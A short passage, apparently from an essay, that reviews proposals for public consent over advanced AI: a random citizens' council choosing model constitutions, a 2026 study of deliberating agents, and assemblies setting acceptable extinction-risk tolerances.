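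Other schemes would not let the public refuse the technology. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans to choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. The council could reject a set of values but not the decision to create superintelligence. A company that adopted none of the three constitutions would lose access to some federal contracts but could keep building.

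Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested software agents that deliberate on people's behalf. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part themselves, and in simulations an agent had more influence if its owner told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The task was to divide a whole budget among four AI safety priorities, so nobody could use it to say that the project should stop.

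*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* says that assemblies are especially good at deciding how much risk a society will bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures or responding to emergencies. An assembly could therefore set the risk tolerance that auditors found missing from the companies' safety frameworks. It might decide, for example, that a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction was acceptable in return for cures for the major diseases, or that no chance of extinction was acceptable. If a company could not show that its system was within the limit, the public would have refused its consent, provided that a government was willing to enforce the refusal.
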